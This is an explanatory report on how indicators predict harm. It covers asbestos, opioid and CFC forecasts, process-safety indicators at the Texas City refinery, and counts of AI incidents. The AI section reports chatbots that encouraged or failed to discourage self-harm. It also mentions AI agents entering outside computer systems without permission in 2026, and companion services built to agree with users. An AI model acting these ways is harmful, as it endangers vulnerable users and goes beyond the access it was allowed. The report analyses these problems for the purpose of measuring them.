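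### What the forecasts got wrong

The best-known British forecast, *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* (Peto, Matthews and colleagues, 1995), used recorded deaths sorted by age and date of birth, rather than this model or any figure for asbestos use. Death rates had risen with age in much the same way in every generation, so Peto and colleagues assumed that younger men's rates would follow the same curve. They forecast a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020. If doctors had simply become better at recognising the disease, the peak would be only 1,300, around 2010. A minister gave Parliament the full range of 1,300 to 3,300 when the latest count was 861 (Hansard, 1995).

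This forecast used an outcome indicator, with early deaths as a leading indicator of later ones. Two later forecasts estimated past exposure instead.

| Forecast | Used deaths up to | Forecast peak in male deaths a year | Recorded male deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peto and colleagues, 1995 | 1991 | 2,700–3,300, around 2020 | 2,085 in 2020 |
| Hodgson and colleagues, 2005 | 2001 | 1,857, around 2013 | 2,091 a year in 2011–2020 |
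| Tan and colleagues, 2010 | 2006 | 2,038, in 2016 | 2,091 a year in 2011–2020 |

The 2020 figure comes from the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2022* (2022). Even the lower end of the 1995 forecast was 29% too high. Tan and colleagues' yearly forecasts for 2011–2020 average about 2,016, 4% below the recorded average. The decline also began about when they forecast. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) give 1,771 male deaths in 2024, compared with 1,783 on a straight line between Tan and colleagues' forecasts for 2020 and 2030. The 2024 figure is provisional, and late registrations added 31 male deaths to the 2023 count.

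*The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) explains why the earlier method failed. During the 1990s, death rates rose more slowly with age than the method assumed, so the curve for older generations did not fit younger ones. The likely cause is that younger men's exposure ended earlier in their lives. In the model above, if one man works with asbestos from age 20 to 50 and another from 20 to 35, at the same dose per year, their death rates at 50 differ by only 1%, because recent exposure has had little time to act. By age 75, the second man's rate is 23% lower. A statistician who saw only deaths before 50 would predict the same later death rates for both men, and would overestimate the second man's rate at 75 by 30%.

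*The European mesothelioma epidemic* (Peto, Decarli and colleagues, 1999) applied the same method to deaths from cancer of the lung's lining in seven countries. It fitted the method to data up to 1989 and checked it against deaths from the early 1990s. The predicted total was very close to the recorded one, at 9,686 deaths among men aged 45 to 84 compared with 9,672, although errors of up to 7% in individual countries partly cancelled out. The paper also forecast that male deaths in Western Europe would rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 around 2018. By 2005, Hodgson and colleagues had reported that death rates in France, Germany and Italy were lower than this forecast. An accurate prediction over four or five years is weak evidence for a twenty-year forecast, especially when the harm takes forty years to appear.

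Forecasts from exposure models were wrong too. Hodgson and colleagues' predicted peak for men was about 11% too low, and more than half of the gap between it and Tan and colleagues' later prediction came from new population projections. The dose was the same, but more of the exposed men were expected to live long enough to develop the disease. Hodgson and colleagues' forecast for women was much worse. They assumed that female deaths would keep their past relationship to male deaths and predicted a peak of 276 a year, but the average for 2011–2020 was 417. Most men developed the disease because of their work, whereas only about a third of the women's cases in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with an asbestos worker. The rest were probably caused by asbestos in buildings and elsewhere in the environment, which the trend in men's deaths can't reflect.

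### Why tonnes of asbestos mislead

These exposure models are only partly input forecasts, because the statisticians inferred past exposure from the deaths themselves. When Hodgson and colleagues compared the inferred exposure with asbestos imports, it resembled imports of brown and blue asbestos. White asbestos (chrysotile) had no weight in the best match.

The total tonnage of asbestos imported would have been a poor guide to mesothelioma deaths, because some types are far more dangerous than others. *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer* (2000), a review of studies of exposed workers, puts the mesothelioma risk from equal exposure to white, brown and blue asbestos at roughly 1 : 100 : 500. White asbestos made up 88% of British imports between 1955 and 1990. If the other 12% had all been brown, and each tonne had released the same amount of dust, it would have caused 93%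 of the mesothelioma deaths. In that case, doubling imports of white asbestos would have raised deaths by only 7%.

Asbestos fibres in the lungs are a better measure because they show the dose people received. In *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*, Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2018) counted brown, blue and related fibres in lung tissue removed during surgery for lung cancer or a collapsed lung. They estimated an average of 62 fibres per milligram in men born in 1940–44 and 11 in men born in 1960–64. Deaths from mesothelioma by age 50 fell from 184 to 35 per million men between the same two groups. Fibres fell to 18% of their former level and deaths to 19%, so harm per fibre hardly changed. The estimated risk per fibre was about 1.7 times as high in men as in women. Gilham and colleagues trust the women's figure more for future risks, because a few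 very heavily exposed men dominate the male data.

Counts of asbestos fibres in people's lungs can help predict mesothelioma deaths decades ahead. Deaths up to 2001 contained almost no information about exposure after 1980, so forecasters need another source for recent years. People born since 1965 who never worked in a risky trade have about 1 fibre per milligram of lung tissue, which implies that about 1 in 10,000 will die of mesothelioma. But of the roughly 60 people in the sample who had done such work since 1980, 12 had enough fibres to imply a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Forecasts beyond 2040 depend on assumptions about exposure after 1980. Tan and colleagues calculate that deaths would decline much more slowly if exposure had levelled off in 1978.

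A few researchers use asbestos consumption itself to forecast deaths. *Effect of Asbestos Consumption on Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma in Italy* forecasts that deaths in Italy peak at 1,122 in 2021 and fall to 344 in 2039. Testing that decline will take years of death records. *Mesothelioma risk after 40 years since first exposure to asbestos* (2014) gives one reason for caution. It pooled data on 22,048 exposed people and found that the risk of mesothelioma in the lung's lining grew more slowly from about 45 years after first exposure.

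### Opioids: a new driver replaces the old one

Between 1999 and 2010, both sales of opioid painkillers and deaths from them rose about fourfold in the United States, so prescribing looked like a good input indicator. Prescribing then fell, but opioid deaths kept rising. The table uses rounded figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The synthetic opioids in it are mostly fentanyl, which is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin.

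| Year | Opioid prescriptions per 100 people | Opioid overdose deaths | Deaths involving synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 81 | 23,200 | 2,600 |
| 2015 | 71 | 33,100 | 9,600 |
| 2017 | 59 | 47,600 | 28,500 |
| 2020 | 43 | 68,600 | 56,500 |
| 2023 | 38 | 79,400 | 72,800 |

Heroin deaths rose first, from about 3,000 in 2010 to more than 15,000 in 2016. From about 2013, traffickers mixed illicitly made fentanyl into heroin and counterfeit pills, and by 2023 heroin deaths had fallen below 4,000 because fentanyl had largely displaced it. Opioid deaths per 100,000 prescriptions rose from about 9 in 2012 to about 63 in 2023. Most of the later deaths came from drugs that no pharmacy had dispensed, so the increase does not mean that prescriptions became seven times as dangerous.

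Economists and doctors disagree about how far the cuts in prescribing pushed people towards illicit drugs. The clearest evidence that they did comes from August 2010, when the manufacturer of OxyContin, a widely misused painkiller, made the pills harder to crush and inject. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths then grew faster in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, estimated that each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. But both studies measured the effect of changing the pill, and cutting prescriptions may have a different effect.

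Compton, Jones and Baldwin (2016), in *Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use*, argued that heroin use had begun to rise before most of the new restrictions. They attributed the rise more to cheap, pure heroin, and noted that only a small minority of people who misuse painkillers start using heroin. A study of state laws by Dowell and colleagues (2016) gives this view some support. It found that states which regulated pain clinics and required doctors to check patients' prescription records cut the amount of opioids prescribed by 8% and deaths from prescription opioids by 12%, with no sign of a rise in heroin deaths.

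Results for individual patients are more worrying. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed patients on long-term opioids and counted 9.3 overdoses per 100 patient-years after a dose reduction, compared with 5.5 without one. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, so the reduction may not explain the whole difference.

Restrictions probably moved some dependent people to heroin in the years after 2010, but they explain much less of the fentanyl deaths. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern states, where heroin was mostly a powder that dealers could easily mix with it, and reached the west years later, although prescribing was falling in both. Earlier prescribing had also helped to increase the number of people dependent on opioids, and that number did not fall at once when new prescriptions were reduced. When fentanyl arrived, those people were exposed to a much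 more lethal drug.

Police laboratory data did provide an input indicator for fentanyl. American laboratories identified the drug in about 1,000 samples in 2013 and about 100,000 in 2019. Seizures depend on police effort, but that cannot explain a hundredfold rise. Prescription data did not predict the later reversal either, since opioid deaths fell by about a third in 2024, when prescribing had already been declining for twelve years.

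### Ozone: a reaction that the models left out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

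This warning was based on the driver, years before anyone had measured a loss. Forecasts of the loss varied widely as chemists revised the reaction rates. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that steady CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2% to 4%.

The following year, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third, from around 300 units in the 1960s to around 200 in 1984. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them.

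Industry had reported CFC production fairly well, but the models lacked part of the chemistry, which better production statistics would not have revealed. The reaction that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. Over Antarctica the ozone disappeared much lower down. Clouds of ice and nitric acid form at that height in the dark polar winter, and on their surfaces harmless chlorine compounds turn into a form that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms.

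The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 and later tightened, banned almost all production of CFCs by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* notes that countries had been reporting almost no production.

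Scientists inferred the missing emissions from the stock equation:

emissions = change in the stock + amount removed.

The atmosphere then held roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11. With an average lifetime of 52 years, about 102,000 tonnes break down each year. If the stock falls by 52,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must be 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 37,000, emissions must be 65,000. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates an increase of this size, 15,000 tonnes or about 30%, with a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes.

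*Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* raises doubts about two parts of the calculation, the gas's lifetime and the leaks from old refrigerators and foam. If the lifetime were 57 years, estimated emissions would be about 9,000 tonnes lower in every year, but the rise between two years would be the same. Old equipment should leak less as its contents run out, so leaks are also a poor explanation for a rise. Natural changes in the stratosphere are a more serious alternative, and Montzka and colleagues thought they might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

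*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* summarises regional measurements that traced about 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The same region was releasing more carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which are associated with making CFC-11, so factories there were probably producing new CFC-11 and not just releasing old stocks. Global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back by 2019, after the increase was discovered and China tightened enforcement.

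Ozone loss is an outcome indicator, while the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere measures the stock. In 2018, concentration measurements were enough to reveal unexpected emissions, so nobody had to wait for thinner ozone or more skin cancer. Production reports still have gaps. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that factories are making more unreported CFCs as by-products or as raw materials for other chemicals, a use that the treaty allows.

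### Four conditions for an input indicator

Leaving aside delays, the link between an input indicator and the harm can be written as

H = (I / c) × (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + …),

where H is the harm, I the amount counted, and c the share of the driver that the count covers. Each s is the share of one type of driver in the total, and each h is the harm that one unit of that type does. The indicator predicts harm well if four conditions hold: scientists know the mechanism, the count covers the whole driver, the mix of types is stable, and harm per unit stays roughly constant.

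Suppose the number of sources counted falls from 100 to 50, and each source does 1 unit of harm. Meanwhile, 30 sources of a new type appear that nobody counts, each ten times as harmful. The indicator has halved, but total harm has risen from 100 units to 350.

Understanding the mechanism comes first because it determines which variables belong in the equation. Molina and Rowland correctly identified CFCs as the driver and a reaction by which their chlorine destroys ozone. That was enough to justify action, but not to calculate the size, place or season of the ozone loss. A partly understood mechanism may justify cutting the driver while giving little support to a claim that some amount of it is safe.

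A count that always misses 20% of the total can still predict a trend, because it rises and falls with the true total. The prediction can fail if coverage changes, and a ban or a tax can cause this by giving producers a reason to hide what they make. Reported CFC-11 production was most misleading after the ban took full effect. A count of publicly released AI systems would have a similar gap if incidents arose in systems that companies ran only internally.

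A changing mix is easier to handle if statisticians record each type separately. Import figures for each kind of asbestos would have been far more useful than total tonnage. But this works only for types that already have a category. Prescription counts would not have included illicit fentanyl, however finely the CDC divided them, so someone also has to look for substitutes outside the official count.

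Harm per unit of the driver can change even if the mix does not. For example, fewer people die from the same amount of fentanyl as more people use naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Harm per unit can also depend on whether the driver is rising or falling. Antibiotic resistance, for instance, may persist after doctors stop prescribing a drug. An estimate made while the driver was rising may then poorly predict how much a cut would help.

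The four conditions can hold for years and then fail, so a good past correlation is not enough. Opioid sales and deaths rose together for a decade before their trends diverged. Analysts can check the conditions by comparing the input with a measure one step further down the chain, such as production with the gas in the air, imports with fibres in lungs, or prescriptions with the drugs found in people who have died. If the two stop moving together as expected, one of the conditions has probably failed. This check can also be slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2012, but Montzka and colleagues did not publish the discrepancy until six years later. For asbestos, a comparison with deaths would take decades, but lung samples can show within a few years of exposure whether controls are working.

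## Do small failures warn of large accidents?

Small failures warn of a large accident when they show that the safeguards against that accident are weakening. In an oil refinery, leaks, overfilled vessels and faulty alarms can warn of an explosion, but falls and vehicle accidents reveal little about that risk. BP's managers relied too heavily on the injury rate to judge safety at their refinery in Texas City, Texas, where the rate was low and falling before an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005.

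### What the injury rate showed at Texas City

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the accident and describes the sequence in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers restarting part of the plant after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control-room display showed 2.4 metres of liquid in the tower, but the level was actually 48 metres. The liquid then overflowed into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. It poured into an old disposal drum, shot out of the top of the drum's open stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. All the people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers.

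Before the accident, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, according to Andrew Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators*. The rate improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the refinery that year, two of them in accidents involving the chemical process, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths.

Even an accurate injury rate would have been a poor guide to explosions. Safety specialists separate personal safety, which covers everyday accidents such as falls, crushed hands and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases. Everyday accidents cause most injuries. Suppose a site records 100 injuries a year, 96 from everyday accidents and 4 from leaks and fires. If injuries from everyday accidents halve while those from leaks and fires double, the total falls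 from 100 to 56, and the site looks much safer even though an explosion has become more likely. Hopkins remarks that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's flights by its rate of staff injuries.

A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reviewed BP's five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that falling injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence" among managers. BP tracked some figures relevant to explosions but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. Federal inspectors also relied on injury rates. They concentrated on sites where the rates were high, and CSB found that this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. After the explosion, the inspectors identified 301 wilful violations at Texas City.

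The Baker panel recommended that BP adopt an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators of process safety. The most important would be a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries caused by the process. The panel also wanted a significant part of refinery managers' pay to depend on process safety. A count that affects pay needs strict definitions, so the panel specified which events qualify as fires. It included even a short circuit in a 120-volt switch but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

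### Is a small leak a leading or a lagging indicator?

Hopkins pointed out that the panel had criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators but recommended a combined count that was itself lagging. He thought BP's real mistake was using a measure of personal safety to judge process safety.

Hopkins found similar confusion in the guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2006. The guide formally defines leading and lagging indicators, lists many examples, and gives a general rule that leading indicators measure protective inputs and lagging ones measure outcomes. Hopkins applied all three to the same measures and got different answers.

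| Measure | Formal definition | Most of the guide's examples | Input or outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins concluded that an indicator's label matters much less than whether the events it counts are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. A refinery with a one in 30 risk of a major explosion each year has an 84% chance of getting through five years without one. If the risk triples to one in 10, the chance is still 59%, so five quiet years are weak evidence of safety. Leak counts are far more informative. Leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If leaks occur independently, two yearly counts of that size would typically differ by about 30 through chance,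 so luck can hardly explain the rise.

His practical rule was to count the events closest to the disaster in the causal chain that are still common enough to count. Alarm failures in use are therefore better evidence than overdue alarm tests, provided there are enough failures. Managers can also distort a measure of activity without lying. If their bonus depends on how many people they train, they can shorten the course, whereas understating the number of failed valves takes some dishonesty.

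*Safety Science* printed Hopkins's paper in 2009 with replies from academics and practitioners. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, divides the respondents into two groups. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about its meaning. Woods, Wreathall and Zwetsloot preferred to discuss other matters, such as whether an indicator helps an organisation to learn, and Wreathall called his reply "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Hopkins answered that people were using two definitions. One classes indicators as leading or lagging relative to the failure of a particular safeguard, and the other relative to the escape of a dangerous substance.

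Mazri adds a definition that both leave out, in which leading indicators track changes in an organisation that make it more or less vulnerable. He notes that economists broadly agree on what a turning point is, but safety specialists might use the term for an accident, a weakened safeguard or a change in how a company works. He concludes that "leading" describes how people use an indicator, not a fixed property of it.

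Ian Travers, who helped to write the British guide, argues in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator* (2016) that a near miss is always an unwanted outcome, because some safeguard has already failed. His example is a storage tank with a gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic cut-out. Operators should stop filling before the level reaches the alarm, so if the alarm sounds, normal control has failed, even though the alarm worked and nothing spilled.

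Travers is right that the alarm in this example lags the failure of level control, but it can also come before an overflow. The word "never" therefore holds only if the harm in question is the failure of that safeguard. He is more persuasive in his practical worry that managers who treat near misses as lucky escapes may ignore them, and that a preference for leading indicators can push companies towards obscure measures of little value. Earlier, while at the regulator, Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008), in *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, had advised companies to set lagging indicators at the earliest detectable deviation and not to worry much about the label. A lagging indicator set this way gives early warning.

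### The four tiers

After Texas City, the chemical and oil industries agreed on common definitions. The American Petroleum Institute published a four-tier standard in 2010, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, aligned its own guide with it. The table follows CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) and uses the gas limits for outdoor releases.

| Tier | What companies count | Examples |
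|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, fire damage of at least $100,000, an official evacuation, or 500 kg of flammable gas escaping within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious injury that needs recording, fire damage of $2,500 to $100,000, or 50 to 500 kg of flammable gas escaping within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to safety barriers | A smaller leak, a relief valve opening, an emergency shutdown, or a pipe wall that an inspector finds too thin |
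| 4 | Performance of management systems | Results of safety audits and management reviews, or checks on whether staff follow procedures |

Companies can compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures because the definitions are the same everywhere, but Tiers 3 and 4 depend too much on the individual plant to be compared this way. CCPS describes Tier 2 events as leading indicators for Tier 1. It accepts that Tier 3 near misses could count as lagging indicators, since something has usually gone wrong already, but notes that many companies use them as a substitute for leading indicators.

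The limits between tiers are partly arbitrary. A leak of 1,400 kg of petrol from a pipe within an hour is a Tier 1 event, but the same amount leaking over two weeks falls outside the top two tiers, even though the slow leak may be a better sign of corrosion. Companies can also weight Tier 1 events by severity, with up to 27 points for harm to people. Two deaths already score 27, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would have scored the same.

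For Tiers 1 and 2, the industry multiplies the number of events by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked, which gives roughly the number of events per 100 full-time workers a year. Hours worked are a natural measure of exposure for falls, but a weaker one for leaks. A plant with 4 events and 2 million hours has a rate of 0.4. If automation halves the hours worked and the plant still has 4 events, the rate doubles to 0.8 although the pipes leak no more than before.

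### Does the bottom of the pyramid predict the top?

The tiers form a pyramid, with many small events at the bottom and few disasters at the top. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and estimated in the 1930s that for every serious injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that cutting minor accidents would cut major ones in proportion. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who considered that a misinterpretation.

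Mazri objects that Heinrich and his successors studied workplace injuries, and that nobody has proved a similar linear relationship for process accidents. Large accidents are so rare that the data are thin, and the same leak may disperse harmlessly or explode depending on what happens next. A pyramid shape also doesn't show that small failures predict large accidents. Bicycle falls and plane crashes would form a pyramid too, even though reducing bicycle falls would not make flying safer.

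A calculation with Travers's storage tank shows why the ratio between tiers can't be fixed. If operators fill tanks 1,000 times a year and the level goes too high in 1 filling out of 100, the site has 10 near misses a year. If operators then fail to respond to the alarm in 1 case out of 10, and the automatic cut-out fails in 1 of every 100 of those cases, the site would average 0.01 overflows a year, or one a century.

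If the gauges deteriorate and the level goes too high twice as often, near misses and expected overflows both double, so the near-miss count gives a good warning. If instead the cut-outs jam without anyone noticing, the site still has 10 near misses a year but can expect an overflow every year, a hundred times as often as before. Near misses show the weakness of the safeguards that failed, but they may show nothing about safeguards that haven't yet been needed. Operators can learn about those only by testing them, so overdue tests deserve attention even though they are further from a disaster than near misses are.

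The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. At Texas City, several instruments and alarms gave false readings on the same day. If poor maintenance disables the gauge, the alarm and the cut-out together, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the risk.

The British guide offers a way to test prediction on a smaller scale. A company can check whether alarms with overdue tests fail more often when needed, instead of trying to link overdue maintenance to explosions. Mazri considers this link much easier to establish because the causal chain is short, but the check does not account for how safeguards affect one another.

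Hopkins cites research by Barry Turner showing that virtually every major accident followed warning signs. But investigators who start from accidents don't see the plants that had the same warnings and no disaster, so this finding doesn't show how often warnings lead to accidents. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year and one catastrophic explosion, so nearly every leak is a false alarm if treated as a forecast of disaster. Repairing the cause is still often worthwhile, since a repair costs little compared with an explosion and the leak itself may do harm.

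Counts can miss warning signs that happen too rarely to give a useful rate. Before an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, for example, equipment became unusually cold, and the company did not treat this as a warning. Formal risk assessments can miss such dangers too. In 2003, BP's assessment of the 80 greatest accident risks at Texas City left out the unit that later exploded and all the disposal drums. A separate environmental assessment had ranked releases from those drums and from relief valves as its second-greatest concern.

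### Which small failures count as warnings

To decide whether a small failure warns of a larger accident, investigators need to ask which safeguard failed, not how badly anyone was hurt. CCPS gives the example of a worker who falls from a ladder beside a chemical unit. An ordinary fall is not a process safety event, but a fall caused by a chemical release is, even if the injuries are identical.

| Small failure | Does it share causes with an explosion? |
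|---|---|
| Leak from a corroded pipe | Yes, corrosion can also rupture a larger pipe |
| Level or pressure beyond normal limits | Yes, the same control failure can release the contents |
| Maintenance without the required permit | Often, if the work opens equipment that holds dangerous material |
| Slip, fall or vehicle accident | Rarely, unless a release caused it or the vehicle hit process equipment |

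Poor management could link minor injuries to major accidents, since a company that neglects handrails may also neglect pipes. But BP reduced the injury rate at its Texas City refinery while much of the equipment was in disrepair. Once managers work hard to prevent one kind of accident, its rate is no longer a reliable sign of how they handle the other.

A change in the number of reported near misses may also come from a change in reporting. CCPS notes that reports often rise when a company starts a near-miss programme, and treats an early rise as a good sign. Baker and colleagues thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting, so part of the recorded rise in leaks at Texas City might reflect better reporting. Automatic records can help to distinguish an increase in reporting from an increase in near misses. If workers report twice as many high tank levels but the instruments log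 the same number as before, the rise in reports is probably due to better reporting rather than greater danger.

An incident is an outcome indicator for the harm it caused, and it may also be a leading indicator for a larger harm of the same kind. A small fire from a leaking valve counts both as damage and as a warning about explosions, while a broken ankle on the stairs counts only as an injury. Whether the incidents involve refineries or AI systems, a database that lists only their dates and severity isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Investigators also have to record which safeguards failed, which ones worked, and what would have happened if the last working safeguard had failed too.

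## What can counts of AI incidents show?

Counts of AI incidents can show that a kind of harm happens and give a minimum for how often. They can't show by themselves whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because counts also rise when people use AI more or when journalists and companies report a larger share of what goes wrong. Incidents also reach the public record late. In four cases from 2026 in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, it took the public between ten days and about four months to learn which developer's system was involved.

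### Where the records come from

Most public counts of AI incidents come from databases of news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database and editors check them. It held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

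Much of this sixfold difference comes from differences in method. The OECD's software may treat articles about one event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart, so a lawsuit that follows a death by months can be counted as a second incident. It also includes general articles about a danger. The AI Incident Database filters more strictly, but its editors sometimes group several related events under one title.

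A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in such a database. Someone must detect it, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, only 1.6% would enter the database. If the pass rate at one filter then rose from half to three quarters because reporters had become more interested in AI, the count would grow by 50% with no change in harm.

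Laws that require companies to report incidents have added little to the public counts. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postpones the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so few reports on those systems are likely before then.

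California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require incident reports from only a handful of frontier AI developers, and only for catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires public disclosure of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI as of May 2026.

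Developers' announcements are another source. They can contain details that journalists could not obtain, such as the number of test runs a company checked, but the company decides what to look for and whether to publish what it finds.

### What a count multiplies together

Whatever the source, a count of incidents depends on exposure and harm per exposure, as total harm does, and also on the share of cases that someone reports:

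recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported.

Recorded incidents triple if exposure triples, harm per exposure halves and the share reported doubles. They also triple if exposure triples and nothing else changes, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They want to know the number of conversations in which an American user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimate it in three steps.

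1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI services fell from about 75% to about 60%. These figures imply 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
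3. OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues infer that the default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: those with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
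| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Harm per conversation fell by 44%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The first figure helps show whether chatbots have become safer to confide in, and the second is more useful to a health ministry planning its crisis services. The number of database entries grew much faster than either exposure or harm. If the estimates are right, the share of harmful conversations that appeared in the database more than tripled, but only to about three in a million.

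Even that comparison is rough, because some entries do not describe single conversations. The 12 entries for 2025 include three safety tests and three general reports, one of them on OpenAI's statement about its users. Two of these general reports raised the software's estimate of recorded harm from 2 cases to between 10,014 and 110,025. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

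### How far the self-harm estimate depends on OpenAI

The 0.15% and the test results both come from OpenAI. The estimate uses the same 0.15% for every week, so exposure triples only because the number of users does. If distressed people took up chatbots faster than everyone else, exposure more than tripled. The estimate also assumes a constant 60% for the first 19 months, so the whole fall in harm per conversation comes from model changes between August and December 2025, as measured by OpenAI's own tests.

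Harm per conversation would still have fallen if other companies' chatbots had about 35% of the conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all. Undesired responses would then make up about 43% of the year's conversations instead of 33%, and the total would be about 5 million. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, although Gemini is the second most popular chatbot.

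A more serious concern is that the tests may not resemble real use. Models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer, and several of the deaths that led to lawsuits followed exchanges of thousands of messages. Many of the best-known cases also involve teenagers, some of whom prefer services that offer artificial companions designed to agree with them. OpenAI's figures may not apply well to those services.

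Mengesha and colleagues allow for error by drawing thousands of random combinations of estimates, letting each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In 59% of the draws, exposure rose and harm per exposure fell. In 10% both rose, and the rest were too close to call. These percentages depend on the error factors, which they chose by judgment.

Yearly totals also don't show how the weekly number of harmful conversations changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The December figure was close to the January 2024 one, although there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods makes a rise and reversal like this one look like a steady change.

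### A test against mandatory reports

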